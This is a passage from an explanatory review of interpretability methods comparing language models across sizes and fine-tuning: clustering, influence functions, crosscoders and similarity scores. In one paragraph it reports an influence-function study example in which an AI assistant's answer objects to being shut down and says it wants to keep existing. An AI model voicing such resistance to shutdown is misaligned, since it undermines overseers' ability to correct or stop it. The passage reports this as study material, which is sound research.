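| Double spaces elsewhere | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 |

Losses of 0.90 and 0.10 correspond to probabilities of about 41% and 90%. Larger models predict most tokens better, so the researcher needs to subtract the 0.20 drop on comparable tokens from the drop of 0.80. The remaining 0.60 would support the claim that the larger model has learned something specifically about answer options. If both models had a loss of 0.05, both would predict the format well, and the difference between the plots would have to come from something else, such as how each model stores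 the format, the sampling or UMAP.

A low loss can also create a group by itself. The susceptibility formula splits into two terms:

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w)] + Cov[φ_C(w), L(w)].

Suppose a model gives a token a probability close to 1, and this stays true when the sampler changes the model's weights. The token's loss ℓ_xy then hardly varies, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is the same for every token, so all such tokens get nearly the same vector, whatever the reason the model predicts them well. Double spaces might therefore move closer together in a larger model only because it predicts them well. To rule this out, the researcher can check whether double spaces are closer to one another than to unrelated tokens that the model predicts equally well.

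### Conductance on a small graph

Conductance replaces the visual judgement with a number. For a set of tokens S in a graph of links,

conductance(S) = w(S, rest)/min(vol(S), vol(rest)).

Here w(S, rest) is the total weight of the links between S and the other tokens, and vol(S) is the sum of the link weights of each member of S, so a link between two members counts twice. Gordon and colleagues give the link between two tokens the weight exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where d is the distance between them and σ₁ and σ₂ are the distances from each token to its 45th-nearest neighbour. Distances tend to be larger when vectors have more entries, and dividing by σ₁σ₂ adjusts for this, which makes graphs from different models easier to compare.

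Suppose a graph has three months and three first names, and every link has weight 1.

| Model | Links between months | Links between months and names | Links between names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | January–March, March–July, January–July | July–Jill | Jill–Lynn, Lynn–Steve, Jill–Steve |
| Large | January–March | January–Jill, March–Lynn, July–Lynn, July–Steve | Jill–Steve, Lynn–Steve |

In the small model, the months and the names each have a volume of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. One link crosses between them, so the conductance of the months is 1/7 ≈ 0.14. In the large model, the months have a volume of 2 × 1 + 4 = 6 and the names have a volume of 8. Four links cross between them, so the conductance of the months is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The months have largely stopped being a group, although January and March are still neighbours.

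### The 14M clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues tested whether their 510 clusters from Pythia-14M also exist in larger models. They computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five other Pythia models, from 31M to 1.4B, built a new graph for each model, and measured the conductance of the original clusters in it. The clusters had conductance "significantly below 1" in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets. They conclude that the clusters are coherent at larger sizes and are not artefacts of the small model.

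Random sets are a weak null model here. In a random set the size of an average cluster, only about one link in 800 leads to another member, so the conductance is about 0.999 in any model. A set that kept 10% of its link weight inside would have a conductance of 0.9. Its internal share would be 80 times that expected by chance, but it would still be badly separated from its surroundings. A result below 1 therefore doesn't show whether a cluster has stayed intact or nearly dissolved.

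Tokens that look alike may also stay close in any model. A stricter null model would match each cluster for its tokens and their sources. For the cluster of multiplication signs, the matched set would consist of other asterisks from the same sources that the algorithm left out of the cluster. In an invented example, the conductances might be:

| Set | 14M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 0.15 | 0.60 |
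| Same tokens and sources, outside the cluster | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Random tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cluster persists in the larger model when compared with random tokens but not when compared with the matched set, because asterisks from these sources stay fairly close whether or not they belonged to the cluster. The matched comparison fails when a cluster contains nearly every occurrence of its token in a source, since almost no matched tokens remain.

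An untrained network of each size would help in those cases. If a cluster from the trained 14M model had about the same conductance in the trained and untrained 1.4B models, its persistence would not show that the larger model had learned the pattern. The usual sampler moves downhill on the loss, so it would begin to train an untrained network. The version with Gaussian noise avoids this, but the researcher would also have to use it on the trained models for a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that training matters. In their plots, kinds of token such as numbers, word endings and brackets showed little separation after 900 of 50,000 training steps but separated later.

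Selection also affects the comparison, because the search keeps the sets with the lowest conductance in the 14M model, and some of those values are low partly by chance. The sets' conductance would probably rise even if the researcher ran the sampler again on the same model. The researcher should therefore compare any rise between 14M and 1.4B with the rise in a repeated run and in 14M models trained from other seeds.

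### Fewer clusters, but different settings

Gordon and colleagues also ran their clustering algorithm separately on each model. It found fewer clusters in the larger models, and most of the patterns in those clusters had already appeared in the 14M model.

| Model | Clusters | Parts measured | Sampler steps between draws | nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 510 | 32 | 55 | 3 |
| 31M | 358 | 56 | 120 | 3 |
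| 70M | 254 | 56 | 200 | 3 |
| 160M | 311 | 158 | 140 | 3 |
| 410M | 241 | 410 | 160 | 10 |
| 1.4B | 249 | 410 | 160 | 10 |

The team suggests that the weights of a large model are harder to sample, that distances become noisier when vectors have more entries, and that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which may blur the groups. It would be odd if larger models really distinguished fewer patterns, and the team does not claim that they do.

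The settings in the table could also explain the differences in the number of clusters. That number has a correlation of −0.94 with the steps between draws and −0.80 with the logarithm of model size, but six models are too few to choose between these explanations. The fairest comparison is between the 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same settings and the same number of measured parts. Their cluster counts are almost equal, at 241 and 249, although the larger model has more than three times as many parameters. The 31M and 70M models also have equal numbers of parts and differ in only one listed setting, the steps between draws, but their counts differ by 104.

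A researcher could choose settings for each model size that raise the average loss by the same amount, and repeat the analysis for several amounts. Using the same settings for every model would not fully solve the problem, because an alteration that ruins a small model might barely affect a large one. To remove the effect of vector length, the researcher could also measure 32 randomly chosen parts of every model and average the results over many random choices. If the 1.4B model still had half as many clusters as the 14M model, the strength of the sampling and the number of parts would both be unlikely explanations.

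### Persistence and difference are separate tests

A group of tokens that persists in five other models is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run, and this is the part of Gordon and colleagues' conclusion that their experiment supports best. However, all six models were trained on the same text, and the team gave them the same 780,000 tokens and used the same algorithm each time. A grouping that came from the choice of text or from the algorithm would therefore persist too. For example, a method that sorted tokens by spelling, without using the model at all, would get a perfect score for persistence.

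A difference between sizes rules out such a method, but different seeds, different settings or plain noise could also produce it.

A method therefore has to pass both tests, and the models' losses can provide suitable cases for each.

| Tokens | Expected result | Likely problem if it doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| Both models predict them well | The group persists | Noise, or settings that differ between the models |
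| Only the larger model predicts them well | The group appears or becomes tighter | The method follows spelling or source |

These expectations may not hold in every case, because two models can predict a token equally well in different ways. One exception is therefore weak evidence against a method, but a method that failed on most of a hundred such groups would be hard to defend.

### Four seeds of one small model

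Wang and colleagues show how much of a plot can change when model size stays the same. Their model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They computed susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens at several points in training and repeated the analysis for all four seeds.

The overall layout was very similar in all four plots. The same kinds of token tended to occupy the same regions, and each plot had a "spacing fin", a protrusion made up of spaces that follow other spaces. The plots' long, thin shape is weak evidence of shared structure, since 95% of the variation in the main model lies along a single direction, which mostly reflects whether a token's susceptibilities are high or low across all heads. The second direction is more informative because in all four seeds it separates out heads that help to continue repeated sequences, although these heads are in different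 places in each seed.

The fin developed differently across seeds. In only two of the four, a group of spacing tokens broke away from the main body partway through training. Wang and colleagues don't know why, and note "some tension in desiring universality" while also wanting a method that detects real differences between seeds.

The observations about double spaces and commas come from one model of each size, so this kind of variation between seeds could explain them. The Pythia models from 14M to 410M each have nine extra seeds, so a researcher could check whether double spaces form a group in most 160M models but few 70M ones.

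### Attention heads in 36 models

Sean Trott used these seeds in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which follows a simple kind of attention head through training. A 1-back head mostly attends to the token immediately before the current one. The study covers nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) and 16 checkpoints per model, all with the same sentences from a set of ten English stories. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score is

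R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n,

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it.

In every model, the highest score among the heads began to rise sharply after roughly 1,000 training steps. Curves from models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score tended to start rising earlier, rise more steeply and reach higher values. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14M model, the heads usually formed in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed.

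How closely the seeds agree indicates how much of the difference between sizes could be noise. Any two curves that start low and climb at about the same time will correlate strongly, so curves with a correlation of 0.95 can still differ substantially. Larger models may score higher because each curve shows the best head in the model, and larger models have more heads to choose from. If the heads' scores varied at random, the best of several hundred would usually beat the best of a few dozen. Taking the best of an equal number of randomly chosen heads from each model would show how much of the effect remains.

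The effect of model size on timing may not apply outside the Pythia family. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, divided training into phases according to how models predict words. Larger Pythia models generally entered these phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models, the smaller one entered them first.

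### From shared words to shared themes

The best-known claim about what changes with model size comes from influence functions, the older kind of measure that Kreer and colleagues adapted. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked training passages by their influence on a fixed set of questions and answers for models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

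In one of the answers, an AI assistant objects to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One, for example, was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the answer but had similar themes. The first, from a science fiction novel, describes a spaceship's computer that is sorry its crew has to leave.

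Other examples followed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the small model's top passages included a court case about clips on a lift, while the large model's included one that works out an average number of friends. For a search algorithm with its variables renamed A, B, C and D, the small model's passage repeated those letters, while the large model's implemented the same algorithm in another programming language. Simple factual questions were an exception, because even the small model's top passages often contained the relevant fact.

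The team selected these examples and sometimes skipped higher-ranked passages to show a more interesting one. They had only one seed at each size and searched only a fraction of the training data. In the printed examples, the small model's scores are 5 to 27 times as high as the large model's, so raw scores are mainly useful for comparisons within a model.

Translation provides a better test, because it keeps the meaning of a text while changing nearly all of its tokens. Grosse and colleagues translated two of the texts into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the English passages that had ranked highest for the originals influenced the translations. In the smallest model, these passages had almost no influence, but their influence grew with model size. This supports the claim that larger models rely more on meaning, but the smallest model may simply have been bad at Korean and Turkish.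 Its loss on the translations would show whether it understood them well enough for a fair comparison.

*Under the Influence* (2026) applied influence functions to small GPT-2 models and grammatical constructions. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", the method surfaced more passages with related constructions as the models grew. The paper predicts less change for sentences that begin with "there is", since a model can handle those by matching a fixed pattern. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) concludes that training data influences models consistently across scale. The two views are compatible if a change in the training data has similar overall effects on small and large models but the few top-ranked passages differ. Grosse and colleagues' evidence concerns only those top passages.

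### What word counts explain at every size

Models of different sizes also agree for reasons that have little to do with their internal structure. Michaelov and colleagues collected the probabilities that more than 1,400 checkpoints assigned to the same words in ordinary sentences. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included some that are not transformers. The team then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple quantities:

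log p(model) ≈ a + b₁ · log p(word) + b₂ · log p(word after the previous four) + b₃ · similarity.

The first quantity is how common the word is in a large collection of text. The second is based on counts of five-word sequences, or of shorter sequences where the longer ones are missing. The third is how close the word's meaning is to that of the preceding text, measured with word vectors from a separate program.

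At the best point in each model's training, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation. The figure then fell, most in the largest models, but never dropped below 50% after the first 128 training steps. Smaller models continued to depend more on how common a word is, while larger ones depended more on the five-word sequences. The results hardly varied between seeds.

A group of tokens, such as the months, could therefore persist across model sizes because every model learned the same counts. The group would still reflect something the models learned, but its persistence would not be evidence that they learned a more abstract category, such as "month". Matched sets for words should control for these counts by pairing each word with others that are about as common and about as predictable from the previous four words.

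Michaelov and colleagues studied predictions, not susceptibilities, and used only whole words from the fifth position in a sentence onwards. Their figures may not apply to the brackets, line breaks and operators that make up many of the 14M clusters. In the largest Pythia models, the three quantities leave up to half of the variation unexplained. This suggests that the most promising words for finding real effects of size are those that a large model, but not a small one, predicts much better than expected from the counts.

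## Which differences do model-comparison methods create themselves?

Some interpretability methods compare two models and return a list of differences or a similarity score. The simplest way to test such a method is to give it the same model twice. The copies are identical, so every difference in the output comes from the method, its settings or the way the researcher prepared the text.

### A model and its copy

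A method without random steps should find no differences between a model and an exact copy, or give the pair the highest possible similarity score. If it doesn't, the likely cause is an error in the code, such as adding an extra space to only one copy's input. A method with random steps, such as training a separate SAE on each copy, may report some differences, and these measure its noise floor.

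The next step is to compare the model with a version retrained from another seed. Even a sound method may well find differences between the two, and any claimed effect of model size has to be larger than these. For fine-tuning, comparing two separately pretrained models sets too strict a standard, because a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. A fairer control is to fine-tune the same base model twice on the same data with different seeds.

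| Pair | What differs | What a sound method returns |
|---|---|---|
| A model and an exact copy | Nothing | Nothing beyond the method's own noise |
| A model and a copy with rotated activations | The numbers inside, but not the behaviour | The same, if the method is meant for models with unrelated internal coordinates |
| Two seeds of one recipe | Weights and incidental behaviour | Some differences, which a claimed effect has to exceed |

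### How a crosscoder can split a shared concept

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to show which latents they share. It reads both models' activations for the same text and computes a single list of latent activities f_j. From that list it reconstructs each model's activations, using a separate direction d_j for each model. For a base model and its chat version, which developers have fine-tuned to answer users, the reconstructions are (leaving out constants)

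ĥ(base) = Σ f_j · d_j(base) and ĥ(chat) = Σ f_j · d_j(chat).

If only the chat model uses a latent, its direction in the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖)/max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)].

A latent with equal lengths has Δ = 0.5, and one with no direction in the base model has Δ = 1. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9. Earlier work had suggested that chat-only latents were concepts introduced by fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found that many of them came from the penalty that keeps the original crosscoder's activity sparse:

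penalty = μ · Σ f_j · (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖).

This is called an L1 penalty. It penalises length, so it can remove a direction that the base model uses. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, and the latent's activity is fixed at 1. In a simplified version of the training objective, training sets each length n to minimise (strength − n)² + μn, which gives n = strength − μ/2. With μ = 1, the length is 0.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The correct value of Δ is 0.75, but the crosscoder gives 1. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is still in the base model's activations, in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

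The penalty is also the same whether a concept is represented by one shared latent or two exclusive ones. If a concept has length 1 in both models, a shared latent with activity 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together have a total penalty of 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. Minder and colleagues call this split "latent decoupling". It has an advantage when a concept is sometimes active in only one of the models, because an accurate description then needs a shared latent and two exclusive ones, while the split version has the same penalty and uses only two latents.

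The calculation also applies to two identical models, where every concept has the same strength in both. The L1 objective doesn't rule out describing the pair entirely with exclusive latents. A limited number of latents and similar starting values for the two directions may make this less likely in practice. Running the method on a model and an exact copy of it would measure how much they help.

### Testing whether a latent is exclusive

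To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues go back to the base model's activations. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base activations on the texts where it is active:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · d(chat) − h(base, x)‖².

They compute β(chat) in the same way and take the ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat). If a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β equals that strength times the share of the latent's active texts in which the concept is present. For example, if the latent is active on 100 texts, and the concept is present at strength 1 in all 100 in the chat model but only 80 in the base model, ν is 0.8. The latent is then mostly shared, even if the lengths of its directions suggest otherwise.

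To tell the two failures apart, the team repeats the calculation with only the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, and again with only the part it misses. A high ratio for the reconstructed part means other latents already represent the concept in the base model, which is decoupling. A high ratio for the part it misses indicates shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues then changed the training objective. Their second crosscoder uses BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalize length. A shared latent counts once toward that limit and a split pair counts twice, so the objective discourages splitting. The table shows how many latents each crosscoder marked as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6.

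| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen model before and after further training on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

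The first three rows are strong evidence that most of the original crosscoder's exclusive latents could be artefacts. The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than they look, because it avoided false claims by marking nothing, even though fine-tuning did change those models. With a strict limit of 0.2 on the ratios, the medical comparison still yields 13 latents for BatchTopK and 7 for L1, so the rule based on lengths missed some candidates. It also missed candidates in the comparison of Gemma's base and chat models, where BatchTopK marked 134 latents as exclusive but 979 had ratios below 0.4. The L1 crosscoder had only 201 below that limit.

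The counts also depend on the chosen limits. Minder and colleagues point out that a truly exclusive latent can have a ratio above zero if it tends to be active together with something in the base model. They therefore checked whether the latents matter for the chat model's predictions. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. Near the start of replies, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high Δ did no better than those with lower Δ, but ranking by the scaling ratios identified latents that did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

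Many of BatchTopK's chat-only latents also make sense for a chat model. One responds to questions about personal experiences. Its activity was 57 when a user asked Gemma about a time it had been scared, but 16 when the same question was about people in general. Others respond to false statements by the user or to requests the model should refuse.

Even these latents reflect the choice of text. About 40% of them are active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, which are probably rare in a base model's training data. In an independently trained L1 crosscoder whose training data didn't include Gemma's chat format, 1.6% of latents were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' own. They suggest that the missing format and the other crosscoder's smaller size may both contribute to the difference. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept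 that fine-tuning created from an old one that the chat model now uses in new situations.

### Anthropic's tool for different model families

BatchTopK can cause the opposite error, hiding real differences, because it favours latents that help reconstruct both models over latents that help reconstruct only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found almost no strictly exclusive latents when they used a standard crosscoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies. Even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Llama direction accounted for an average of only 89% of the combined length of each latent's two directions.

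The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder addresses this problem by reserving some latents for each model. Of its 131,072 latents, 5% can read and reconstruct only the first model's activations, another 5% only the second's, and the rest are shared. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares this design to a bilingual dictionary with extra sections for words that have no translation.

In a copy control, where a researcher gives this tool two identical models, the roughly 13,000 reserved latents would still be exclusive, because the design sets their direction in the other model to zero. Some might never become active, but any that did would have to represent something both models contain. The number of exclusive latents therefore doesn't measure how much two models differ, and each latent needs a separate test.

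Jiralerspong and Bricken first measured errors on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to the first model and 2.5% to the second. They scrambled the second model's coordinates so that the concepts had different directions in each model. Over five seeds, the new crosscoder generally recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard one but also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a reserved section, and others matched no concept. False positives are unavoidable if the reserved sections are too large. With 2,048 latents and 5% reserved for each model, each section would have about 102 latents for 51 exclusive concepts, so at least half of those latents would be duplicates, inactive or wrong.

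For real models, nobody knows which concepts are exclusive, so the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, and Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. A latent's exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. The reserved latents had the top score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents, while shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders.

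The score is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the crosscoder, but a failed translation can also produce a 5. One of the paper's examples of a highly exclusive latent makes Llama write about floating islands, while its translation makes Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen probably has a concept of a floating island that the linear map didn't find. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that an exclusive latent is a direction without a linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept. Translating concepts that both models clearly have, such as colours or weekdays, would show how often the map itself fails.

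The best-supported findings are a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Both scored 5. Steering each latent changed its own model's answers to 30 test questions but had almost no effect in the other model. The tool also found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. The researchers hadn't expected this difference from the comparison model.

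Anthropic reports that the tool found the Communist Party latent in five out of five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four out of five. Only three of these runs repeat the same settings with a new seed; the other two have smaller reserved sections. With the settings fixed, the American exceptionalism latent appeared in two of three runs, as did the latents for narrower topics such as Taiwan. All five runs used the same two models, so they measure noise in the crosscoder and not differences between the models' training runs. The tool found another Communist Party latent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but this is a weak replication because that model is a retrained Qwen model.

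Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most latents marked as exclusive do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They accept this because missing a dangerous difference is worse for an auditor than checking a false one. That is a good argument for using the tool to produce candidates, provided that someone checks them. The researchers had Claude select latents with worrying descriptions and then tested those latents by steering, so they could have missed a real difference whose description sounded harmless. Standard scores would not have helped to choose between the designs, because the standard and new crosscoders explained the same share of variance (0.817) and their latents' descriptions were equally accurate (87.8%).

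### Reading the answers instead

Comparing how two models behave may not require their activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use only the models' written answers. In the simple one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method passes the answers through a third model with an SAE and finds latents that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

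Both methods used 1,000 real user prompts. A language model then judged the resulting statements on 500 new prompts, recording how often a statement applied and, when it did, how often it named the right model. The methods performed about equally well on both measures. The simple method described behaviour more generally, while the SAE method tended to pick out symbols and individual words. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the simple method's output was that the newer version organised information in tables, and the SAE method's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

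If a crosscoder finds a latent for some visible habit, these results mean the researcher should at least check whether a language model that only read the answers would have found it too. They don't show that crosscoders are unnecessary, since neither method examined the compared models' activations. Kempf and colleagues stress that such methods can't find a difference that never appears in the answers, and both missed a difference of this kind in a model with a planted behaviour.

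Methods that compare models' answers also need the copy control. Two batches of answers from one model differ by chance, and a program that always lists differences will list some for them. Predictions based on those differences about which batch is which should be right about half the time on new prompts. Guessing on 20 prompts gets 13 or more right in about 13% of cases, so a listed difference that applies to 20 prompts and predicts 13 of them correctly (65%) may look useful only by chance.

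### What a similarity score depends on

Other methods reduce a comparison to one number. A widely used score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The researcher gives both models the same n tokens, writes their activations as matrices X and Y with one row per token, and subtracts the average from each column. The linear version of the score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two models can have different numbers of columns. CKA is 1 for an exact copy and for a copy with rotated activations, and 0 if no activation in one model correlates with any in the other. It therefore passes both copy controls, but it can still badly misjudge models that differ.

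One reason is that directions with a large variance dominate it. Suppose each model's activations vary in 100 independent directions, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1. If the models share only the large direction, then with plenty of data

CKA = 100²/(100² + 99) ≈ 0.99,

although 99 of the 100 directions are unrelated. If they share the other 99 and differ only in the large one, CKA is 99/(100² + 99) ≈ 0.01. The same score can hide almost every difference or make two largely similar models look unrelated.

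Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B's, but that no dimension exceeds 1.4% in OLMo-3. Such dominant dimensions affect even simple measures like cosine similarity. When the study drew random directions with the same pattern of variance as each model's activations, the 95th percentile of their cosine similarity was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo. A similarity of 0.9 between two concepts would therefore be far higher than expected by chance in OLMo but not in Qwen, so comparing raw values across models would produce a false difference. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance largely removes the problem.

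Small samples raise CKA as well. If both models' activations are pure noise with d independent dimensions, the expected score is approximately

d/(n + d).

With 1,000 tokens, two unrelated models get a similarity score of about 0.33 if each has 500 dimensions and 0.80 if each has 4,000. A researcher who compared two small models and two large ones on the same 1,000 tokens could conclude that models become more alike as they grow. With 100,000 tokens, the scores would be about 0.005 and 0.04.

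Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2021 that a similarity score should pass two tests. It should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. CKA was not sensitive enough because it missed changes outside the few directions with the most variance. Canonical correlation analysis, which gives high- and low-variance directions equal weight, was not specific enough because differences between random seeds masked even large changes. The Procrustes distance, an older measure, did surprisingly well. It rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.

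### Do larger models really become more alike?

Similarity scores are the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and others in 2024, which holds that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or training data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested how much of the measured convergence the scores themselves create. Larger models have wider layers, which raise the score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of passing some threshold by luck, two 6-layer models would produce at least one such match 30% of the time, and two 24-layer models almost always would.

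A permutation test can correct for both. The researcher shuffles the rows of one matrix, so that each token in one model lines up with a random token in the other, and recomputes the score many times. Width and sample size stay the same, so the shuffled scores show what to expect from unrelated models. To correct for the number of layers, the researcher also takes the best layer pair in each shuffle. One simple way to calibrate the result is

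calibrated score = (score − average shuffled score)/(1 − average shuffled score).

Suppose the small models above score 0.45 and the large ones 0.84. The raw scores suggest strong convergence, but after calibration they are 0.18 and 0.20.

After calibration, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the activations disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a follow-up, lists CKA, the Procrustes distance and a version of canonical correlation analysis among the measures whose trend with model size largely vanished. The Procrustes distance had done well in the 2021 tests, so a measure can do well in those tests and still be affected by width and depth.

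Measures of local neighbourhoods kept their trend after calibration. A typical one finds each token's k nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many the two lists share. For unrelated models and n tokens, the expected share is k/(n − 1), or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 tokens, however wide the models are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models come to agree on which things are close together. The paper doesn't claim to have disproved the stronger hypothesis, since failing to find an effect after calibration doesn't show that there is none.

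A permutation test shuffles the tokens to simulate two models with no connection. Two untrained models could still pass it, because reading the same text gives them something in common. Comparing trained pairs with untrained pairs of the same sizes would show how much of the agreement is due to learning.

In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues compared the SAE latents of different language models. They paired latents that were active on the same tokens, measured how similarly the two sets of directions were arranged, and repeated the measurement with random pairs. This baseline is necessary because the similarity measures have no natural zero. But scoring higher than random pairs only shows that the pairing matters. Two SAEs might also do so if most of their latents responded to single words, as happens in random networks.

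### Comparing two models at the wrong layer

A comparison can go wrong even if the measurement works in both models. Reblitz-Richardson changed activations in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and measured whether each model's decision moved more easily in one direction than in the other. An asymmetry score of 0 means the decision moved equally easily in both directions. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20, a gap of 1.03 when calculated from the unrounded scores. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, 0.16 to 1.61, excludes 0, so the two models differed by the usual standard.

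The gap came largely from the choice of layer. In Llama, changing the activations in one of the two directions had a consistent effect at layers 8, 12 and 14, but almost none at layer 16, because the answer was already fixed by then. In OLMo, changes at layer 16 still had an effect. Comparing the models at that layer therefore made a difference in timing look like a difference in how they compute their answers.

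| | Llama | OLMo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| Layer 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

At layer 12, where both models still responded, the gap was a quarter as large, at 0.26. The study gives no confidence interval for this gap, but the intervals for the two models suggest one of roughly −0.09 to 0.61 if their errors are independent, so the data no longer establish a difference in asymmetry. Other differences remained after the correction. Llama's answer is still settled earlier than OLMo's, and a small group of directions reproduced 85% of the effect in Llama at layer 12 but 43% in OLMo.

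More runs at layer 16 would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. It is safer to measure each model at several layers before comparing them, and to match the layers by how far each model has got with the task. The same precaution applies to crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. If one model forms a concept before its chosen layer and the other forms it only afterwards, the concept will look exclusive to the first model even though both have it.

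## Does the method find a difference that is known to be there?

A method that never finds a difference passes every test that compares identical copies of a model, so researchers also need positive controls. In model comparison, these are pairs of models that are known to differ in the property under study.

Sensitivity matters most when a method finds nothing. Suppose 20% of models have some hidden behaviour. Method A detects it in 90% of those models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Method B detects it in only 3% and never raises a false alarm, so it does better on null models. If A finds nothing in a model, the probability of a hidden behaviour falls from 20% to

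(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

If B finds nothing, the probability falls only to 19.5%.

### A chip that engineers understand

Neuroscientists have few positive controls, because nobody knows exactly how a brain computes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started three video games.

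Imitating studies of brain damage, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two games, so a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are specialised for Donkey Kong. But engineers know that these transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, which any program can use. Using another method, the researchers found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of the five shown in the paper is directly connected with brightness.

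Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. It also indicated a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

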